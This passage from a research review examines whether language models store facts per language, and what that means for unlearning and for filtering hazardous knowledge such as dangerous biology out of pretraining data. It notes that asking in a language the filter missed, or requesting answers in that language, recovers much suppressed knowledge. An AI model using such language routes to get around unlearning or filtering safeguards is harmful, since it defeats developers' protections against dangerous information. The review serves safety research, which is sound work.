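When the Persian training text had no sentences naming the subjects, the model kept 6.4 of the 20.6 points that Persian training had added, or a little under a third. Some of that gain could come from better guessing after training on Persian. But the gain was concentrated in facts that the model answered correctly in English. Its Persian accuracy on those facts rose from 28 percent before any Persian training to 40 percent, while its accuracy on the others stayed at 24 percent.

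Oji and colleagues call this transfer very limited, yet it looks large next to the 0.9 percent for Arabic. The fame of the subjects probably explains much of the difference. The median subject with no special tie to Iran appeared about 196,000 times in the English text. If each mention were worth 0.9 percent of a Persian one, together they would be worth nearly 1,800 Persian mentions. The calculation is rough because the models and languages differ and accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line with the number of mentions. But it shows how facts about famous subjects could cross into another language even when each mention contributes almost nothing. Consistent with this, facts about people and places with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred.

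Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied OLMo-7B, an open model trained mostly on English, whose makers published its training text and saved versions from throughout its training. Without changing the training data, the researchers counted the documents containing both the subject and the answer for each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages. By the end of training, the chance of a right answer rose steadily with the logarithm of this count (correlation 0.93 across all languages).

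Some facts didn't fit the pattern. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones, then looked at the right answers below it. There were 134 in French, 190 in Greek and 384 in Catalan, which the researchers attribute mainly to transfer from English. The hidden states for these facts were more similar to those for their English versions than were the hidden states for rare facts the model got wrong, which supports this explanation.

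They may be overestimating the transfer, however. The cutoff for Arabic was 3,485 documents, so a fact that appeared in 3,000 Arabic documents counted as rare. Many of the unexpected right answers were also about continents and religions, where there are few possible answers.

Learning a fact separately in each language therefore seems to be common, with some help from English for well-known names. This agrees with the results of Skow and colleagues, whose models kept far more access to a fact in other languages if they had also learned it in those languages. Separate versions of a fact may still merge as training continues. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) follows BLOOM-560M through its training and describes a shift from language-specific neurons to shared ones. But the neurons it tracks respond to general concepts such as dwellings, and a model could use one neuron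 for "house" in every language while still learning each person's address separately in each language.

### Knowing a fact in one language and missing it in another

Inconsistent answers across languages are easy to find. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* describes a model that correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found unstable answers in four newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick.

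In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model gets a fact wrong in a second language, it usually has the fact but is less sure of it. The usual explanation is that the model lacks the fact in that language. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the strongest models of 2025 and far larger than any in the unlearning experiments. Many of the questions came from ECLeKTic, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. GPT-5 answered correctly in both the original language and another one 51 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 24 percent of the time.

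When Gemini was asked in other languages when the Indian organization Kreeda Bharti was established, its answers clustered around the correct year, 1992. If the fact were missing in Hebrew, for example, we might expect the Hebrew answers to be scattered over centuries. To test this more widely, Piratla and colleagues asked every question ten times in each language and compared the average answers. For about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions, the average in the other languages was as close to the average in the original language as one correct answer is to another. On a multiple-choice test that mixed languages within a question, the figure was 95 percent.

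That is strong evidence against isolated copies, but the method probably overstates how much the models know. The ECLeKTic comparison pools eleven languages, so the average can look right even when one language is wrong. A model that only recognized Kreeda Bharti as a modern Indian organization would also guess years around 1990. A fact with a Wikipedia article in only one language may still appear in other languages elsewhere on the web.

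Names seem to cause much of the difficulty. When the researchers translated a question but kept its names in the original language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy they had lost. Keeping the names gave the models no new information about the answer, so they must have failed to recognize the translated names. This is a problem with reading the question, which fits the third view. It could also help explain why unlearning in English often carries over to languages in the same script.

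### Retrieval or wording

Two studies of smaller models disagree about where the failure occurs. Both use the logit lens to see which answers rank highest in a model's middle layers. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, studied facts that LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M got right in English but wrong in another language. In one case, when LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" ranked first in the middle layers, but the model output the Chinese word for Toronto. On average, the right answer also ranked high in the middle layers and lost its lead only near the end, where the model switches to the language of the question.

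Lu and colleagues found that only 22 percent of Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers came after the model had formed the right answer in English at a middle layer. In the other 78 percent, it had not retrieved the answer at all.

The choice of facts explains some of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues looked only at facts the model could give in English, whereas the 78 percent must include some that it hadn't learned in any language. Their remedy also suggests that wording is only part of the problem, because it corrected only about one wrong answer in six or seven. They replaced the last layers with a simple formula fitted to correct answers, which raised LLaMA2's average accuracy from 71.5 to 76.1 percent and BLOOM's from 43.2 to 51.7.

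Lu and colleagues then repaired both kinds of failure. They took the average hidden state from prompts that included several solved examples and added it to an early layer when the model read a new question. To fix the wording, they added the average difference between the hidden states for translating a word and those for answering a question. Together, the additions raised accuracy by an average of 19 points, and by almost 38 in the language where the model had done worst. Both additions were the same for every question and language, so they can't have supplied the answers, and the model already had many facts that it had seemed to lack in Japanese or Korean.

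Xiang and colleagues similarly brought back forgotten authors by reversing a general shift in the hidden states. In both cases the fact was in the weights, but the model failed to use it. If a model can fail to recall in Korean a fact that is in its weights and that nobody tried to remove, then a missing answer in Korean after unlearning is weak evidence that the fact was erased.

Models also give correct answers in the wrong language without unlearning. *PolyFact* (2026) found that a model often answered in English when the question was in another language that uses the Latin alphabet. Researchers testing unlearning therefore need to count such replies before the unlearning starts, or they may wrongly attribute them to it.

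### Shared middle layers

The best-known support for a common store of knowledge comes from interpretability research. According to Wang and colleagues, Chris Wendler and three coauthors found in 2024 that LLaMA2 passes through English before answering in another language. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the middle layers work in English or in something more neutral. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) concludes that the concept space in these layers is largely centered on English. Wang and colleagues found mostly English words in LLaMA2's middle layers but a mixture of European languages in BLOOM's, which suggests that the language used there depends on the training data.

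A model can form a shared space without English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and found that the middle layers handled the languages in a common way, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also found that the representations of a sentence's translations are most alike in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B.

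Wang and colleagues tested whether hidden states are similar across languages only because the model recognizes the same kind of question. They compared pairs of questions in different languages about the same fact (such as the capital of Canada), about the capitals of two different countries, and about unrelated things. In LLaMA2, the hidden states for unrelated pairs became less alike at about layer 9 of 32, and those for different capitals at layer 12. Those for the same fact stayed alike until layer 28. So for more than a dozen layers, the hidden state carries information specific to that fact in a form that the languages share.

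This favors the third view and is consistent with the unlearning experiments, in which the early and middle layers looked alike across languages. But it concerns how models process well-known facts, such as capitals, which probably appear in the training text in every language. A model could learn such a fact separately in several languages and still represent the answer the same way in each.

The middle layers also contain language-specific features. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that they are "everywhere". It also describes earlier work in which about a quarter of the neurons active in a Japanese task were also active in a Chinese one, and switching off the neurons specific to one language harmed performance in the other. Knowledge that depends on such neurons would be only partly shared between languages.

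Making a model's hidden states more alike across languages doesn't reliably make facts transfer. Gaber and colleagues added a training objective that pulled together the hidden states of translated passages, but this raised the value of a foreign mention only from 0.9 to 2.5 percent. Liu and colleagues saw OLMo's hidden states for some rare facts grow closer to the English ones during training, but the model never learned to answer questions about those facts. Of these three studies, only Blum and colleagues found a close relationship. In their tiny models, how similarly a model represented the same fact in both languages had a correlation of 0.97 with how well it transferred facts between them. Those models had only four kinds of fact to learn, and the answers were spelled the same in both languages.

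## What the results imply for filtering training data

Developers can also keep a fact out of a model by filtering, which means removing the documents that contain it before pretraining. With unlearning, developers try to remove a fact the model has already learned, whereas a filtered model never learns it, as long as the filter caught every document that could have taught it. However, developers can't use filtering to meet a deletion request that arrives after the model is finished.

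Even if unlearning a fact in English leaves it available in Hindi, filtering might not. The unlearned model had already learned the fact, and training on English examples either didn't affect what it had learned in Hindi or only suppressed the fact in English. If a filter removes both the English and the Hindi documents, the model doesn't learn the fact from them in the first place. A perfect filter would produce the retain-only model used in unlearning experiments.

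Experiments that compare the two approaches support this distinction. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights. They compared these with a model trained on the unfiltered data and then modified by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the activations for harmful text. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

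In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering with RMU, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model treated with RMU needed one-thirteenth as much text as the model trained with their strongest filter, because RMU had left much more knowledge to recover.

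A filter can still miss documents, and failed unlearning is weak evidence of how those documents affect a model. Models that researchers had taught a fact in one language, but had not yet tried to change, provide better evidence.

### A filter that misses one language

Suppose an author's details appear in English and Russian documents, and a filter removes all the English documents but none of the Russian ones. A model trained on what remains learns about the author only from Russian text, like the models that Xiang and colleagues taught in Russian, before any unlearning. The false news stories that Lu and Koehn planted simulate the same kind of filter.

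Two results from Xiang and colleagues show how much an English speaker could get from such a model. After being taught in Russian, Qwen scored 95 on Russian questions and 12 on English ones. Telling it to answer the English questions only in Russian added 20 points, for a total of 32. The table gives the same calculation for the other languages. As before, the totals assume that both results come from the same questions.

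| Language the filter missed | Asked and answered in that language | Asked and answered in English | Gain from answering in the missed language | Asked in English, answered in the missed language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 95 | 12 | +20 | 32 |
| German | 90 | 16 | +33 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 11 | +33 | 44 |
| Chinese | 82 | 8 | +11 | 19 |

Someone who asks in English gets about an eighth as many right answers as someone who asks in Russian. Adding one sentence to the question raises this to a third. Skow and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction across their 174 language varieties. But anyone can use translation software to ask in Russian, which should give close to the full 95.

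How much the missed documents matter therefore depends on who is asking. An English-only filter would protect a private person a good deal from casual questions in English, but it would do very little to stop someone determined to find dangerous information who knows or guesses which language to try.

Even Qwen's score of 12 may overstate what it learned about the authors in English, since some right answers could be guesses. The same four models scored between 8 and 14 in English on the 198 authors outside the forget set, so the small number of questions isn't the problem.

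The leak can be much larger in another model. In its single run, Gemma scored 53 in English after it was taught in German. When it was taught in Russian, it scored 24 in English but 62 in German. A developer who tested the filtered model only in English would have missed most of the problem.

False news also spread further than the invented biographies did, probably because the models had already been trained on the true parts of each story in English. A real filter would leave similar background in place, because it would remove the details of a dangerous laboratory method but keep English textbooks on the subject. The scores for the invented biographies may therefore underestimate how far dangerous knowledge would spread. The news experiment may overestimate it, however, because one in six of its articles was false, and a real filter would leave a far smaller share of harmful text.

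### What the views predict about the documents that remain

The three views of storage differ on what a developer gains by filtering one more language. The table shows their predictions for a case where a filter has removed the English documents but left enough Russian and Turkish ones for a model to learn the fact in each language.

| View | Who can get the fact | Effect of removing the Russian documents too |
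|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | Anyone, in any language the model handles well | Almost none, because the Turkish documents still teach the fact to the whole model. |
| Separate copies | People who ask in Russian or Turkish | Russian questions stop working, and Turkish ones still work. |
| Shared fact, language-specific access | People who ask in Russian or Turkish, and to some extent everyone else | Russian questions work much less well. Other languages may also lose some access. |

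Xiang and colleagues also taught Qwen in three languages at once, which provides a way to check this. Each resulting model resembles one whose training data was filtered successfully in two of the five languages but not in the other three. On questions about authors outside the forget set, the models scored 82 to 94 in the languages they were taught in, but only 10 to 26 in the other two. This gap would not exist if a single record served every language equally well.

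The documents in other languages had some effect. The average score in a language the model wasn't taught in was about 10 after teaching in one language and about 18 after three. The model taught in Chinese, German and Russian scored 25 in English, compared with 10 for the model taught only in Russian. A developer who had missed all three languages could therefore have more than halved the English score by filtering out the Chinese and German documents, but people asking in Russian would have noticed almost no difference.

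This pattern fits the third view best. If the copies were strictly separate, learning the facts in more foreign languages would not improve the model's English answers. However, the models taught in three languages also trained on three times as many sentences, so training on that many sentences in Russian alone might have produced some of the improvement.

The number of documents matters too. Let $N_A$ be the number of times the remaining text mentions a fact in language $A$, and let $w$ be the value of a mention in another language as a fraction of a native one. For questions in $A$, the model then has the equivalent of

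$$N_A^{\text{eff}} = N_A + w\sum_{B \neq A} N_B$$

native mentions to learn from. Shared storage in its simplest form means that $w$ is 1, and strictly separate copies mean that it is 0. The third view allows anything in between. Gaber and colleagues' pretraining experiments with English and Arabic put $w$ at about 0.009 in a small model and 0.059 in one with 7 billion weights.

Suppose a filter removes every English mention of a fact but leaves 100 mentions in each of five other languages, including Russian. The next table shows the equivalent number of native mentions before and after the developer also removes the Russian ones.

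| Value of $w$ | English, before | English, after | Russian, before | Russian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared storage) | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.059 | 30 | 24 | 124 | 24 |
| 0.009 | 5 | 4 | 104 | 4 |
| 0 (separate copies) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With either measured value, filtering Russian mainly benefits Russian. English also improves a little, but its figure reaches zero only after the developer filters all five languages. These numbers are only illustrative because they extend the results for English and Arabic to every pair of languages, although closely related languages probably share more. A model's accuracy also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of mentions.

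### When too little text remains to teach the fact

A filter doesn't have to be perfect. If it misses only one Russian web page, the model may not learn the fact in any language. In that case, all three views predict that nobody can extract the fact from the model, and filtering another language would make no difference.

The views also differ when a little text remains in many languages. Suppose a model needs about 50 mentions to learn a fact, and the filter has left 10 in each of ten languages. If the model stores a separate copy for each language, it won't learn the fact, because no language has enough mentions. If storage is shared, the model has 100 mentions and learns the fact, even though a developer who checked each language separately would have found too few to worry about. At the measured values of $w$, the mentions in all ten languages would be equivalent to no more than about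 15 native mentions in any one of them, so the model probably wouldn't learn the fact.

Nobody knows how many mentions of a fact a large model needs to learn it. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous abilities from the few samples that slip through a filter. They mention that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase. Those phrases gave the model many small examples of the same language, so we can't infer whether it would have learned a fact that appeared in only one of them. But the example does show that a model can learn something in a language its developers thought they had left out of the corpus.

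### Filtering experiments on hazardous knowledge

Three recent studies filtered pretraining data to remove dangerous knowledge or a harmless substitute for it, but none reports a test in a language other than English.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on a large collection of English web pages, then on a smaller mixture with more scientific text. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the topics WMDP covers. The strictest version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the web pages. A milder version used a classifier to choose which of these documents to remove.

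The strict filter lowered the score on dangerous biology from 43 to 35 percent on multiple-choice questions that were hard to guess from the options alone. In a second test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and its score fell from 36 to 24 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent in both tests. If we count a score of 25 percent as no access to the knowledge, the filtered model kept 58 percent of the unfiltered model's access in the first test and none in the second. In the first test, it may have used general knowledge of biology to rule out wrong options.

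The list of terms found 98 percent of the relevant documents in a test on scientific papers and English web pages, but it would probably do much worse on Russian text. A document with fewer than two matches stays in the training data without further checks, so even a classifier that could read Russian would never see most of the relevant Russian documents. The filter would still catch some foreign research papers, because scientists in many countries write the names of species, genes and cell lines in Latin letters. It would be more likely to miss a Russian lecture or news article that used everyday words for the same things.

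*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used a classifier to remove training documents that scored high for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing would give 25 percent, the filtered model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The study doesn't report which languages the training documents were in.

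Chen and colleagues compared classifiers, and the one that did best on test documents written by a language model was a poor filter for real documents. When they added it as a second check, filtering slightly raised the model's score on dangerous questions. They suggest that the real documents were too different from the test documents. A Hausa document would differ even more from the English examples that a classifier learned from, so a good test score in English is weak evidence that a filter will work in Hausa.

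Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of FineWeb-Edu, a web collection that *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) lists as English data. Their method hides individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a page on farming can lose a sentence about food poisoning and keep the rest. Compared with their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model took one seven-thousandth of the computing power to train to the same skill at predicting medical text. When the filter removed whole documents, the unfiltered model took about one thirtieth.

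They also tested how much the classifier's mistakes matter by reversing some of its decisions at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made an accurate filter much less effective. They propose making the filter stricter, which removes more harmless text, and training a larger model to compensate.

A stricter filter may not work for a language its classifier can't process. Random mistakes leave scattered pieces of text about the unwanted subject, but a classifier that can't process Russian leaves whole Russian documents intact. If its scores for Russian text are meaningless, a stricter setting will remove harmless and harmful Russian text alike. The developer would need a classifier trained on Russian or would have to discard most of the Russian data.

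Some evidence suggests that filters treat languages differently. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examined a filter meant to remove fine-tuning examples that make a model less safe. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, the filter removed English examples 1.46 times as often as the rest. In a second collection, it again removed English most often, although only 6.7 percent of the examples were in English. The English examples may have contained more of what the filter was meant to remove, so these results don't prove that it missed harmful text in other languages. To find out, researchers would have to label harmful documents in each language and count how many the filter removes.

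Oji and colleagues ran the closest existing test of a partly successful filter in pretraining. They removed harmless facts from the Persian text and left the English text alone. The model kept a little under a third of the gain from Persian training, but it had read about most of the subjects a huge number of times in English. A filter for dangerous knowledge would normally leave far less text about its subject.

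A direct test would need three models pretrained on the same multilingual text. One would have no filter, one would have a filter only for English, and one would have a filter for every language. Researchers could then ask all three the WMDP questions in each language. If $s_0$, $s_E$ and $s_A$ are their scores in one of these languages, the share of access that the English filter leaves there is

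$$\frac{s_E - s_A}{s_0 - s_A}.$$

For example, scores of 45, 40 and 25 percent in Russian would give 0.75. The model with the complete filter serves as the retain-only model. Such a test would be expensive but feasible, since O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

### From invented authors to dangerous skills

The experiments with invented authors are a better guide to private facts than to dangerous skills. A model can't infer an invented author's birthplace from other training data, so without the text that states it, the model can only guess. The same is often true of a private person's address.

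Learning to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure differs from learning facts about an invented author because the knowledge is spread across many documents. If a filter misses the Russian ones, the model might combine their contents with harmless English text about biology, and so perform better in English than the scores for invented authors suggest. But a skill that takes hundreds of documents to learn could also be harder to learn from the few that a filter misses. The existing experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

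O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific knowledge because models learn it from a small part of the training data. They expect filtering to work less well for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. If they are right about scientific knowledge, missing a few hundred documents in another language could make filtering much less effective, since those might be a large share of the documents that contain the knowledge.

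Fine-tuning on a few thousand question-answer pairs does not closely resemble pretraining. Xiang and colleagues caution that facts learned in pretraining may respond differently to unlearning. Such facts may also spread differently between languages.

Every model of known size in the teaching and filtering experiments has fewer than 10 billion weights. Larger models may carry more knowledge from one language to another, as GPT-5 seemed to do for about half of the questions in Piratla and colleagues' tests. That result isn't directly comparable with Qwen's score of 12, but it suggests that a filter that misses Russian text could give English speakers much more access to the unwanted information in a large model than in a small one.

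Filtering also can't control what a model reads after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers to questions about dangerous biology, the models could answer many of the questions. A model that reads Russian and can search the web could use a Russian document in the same way, even if the filter had removed every copy of that document from its training data.
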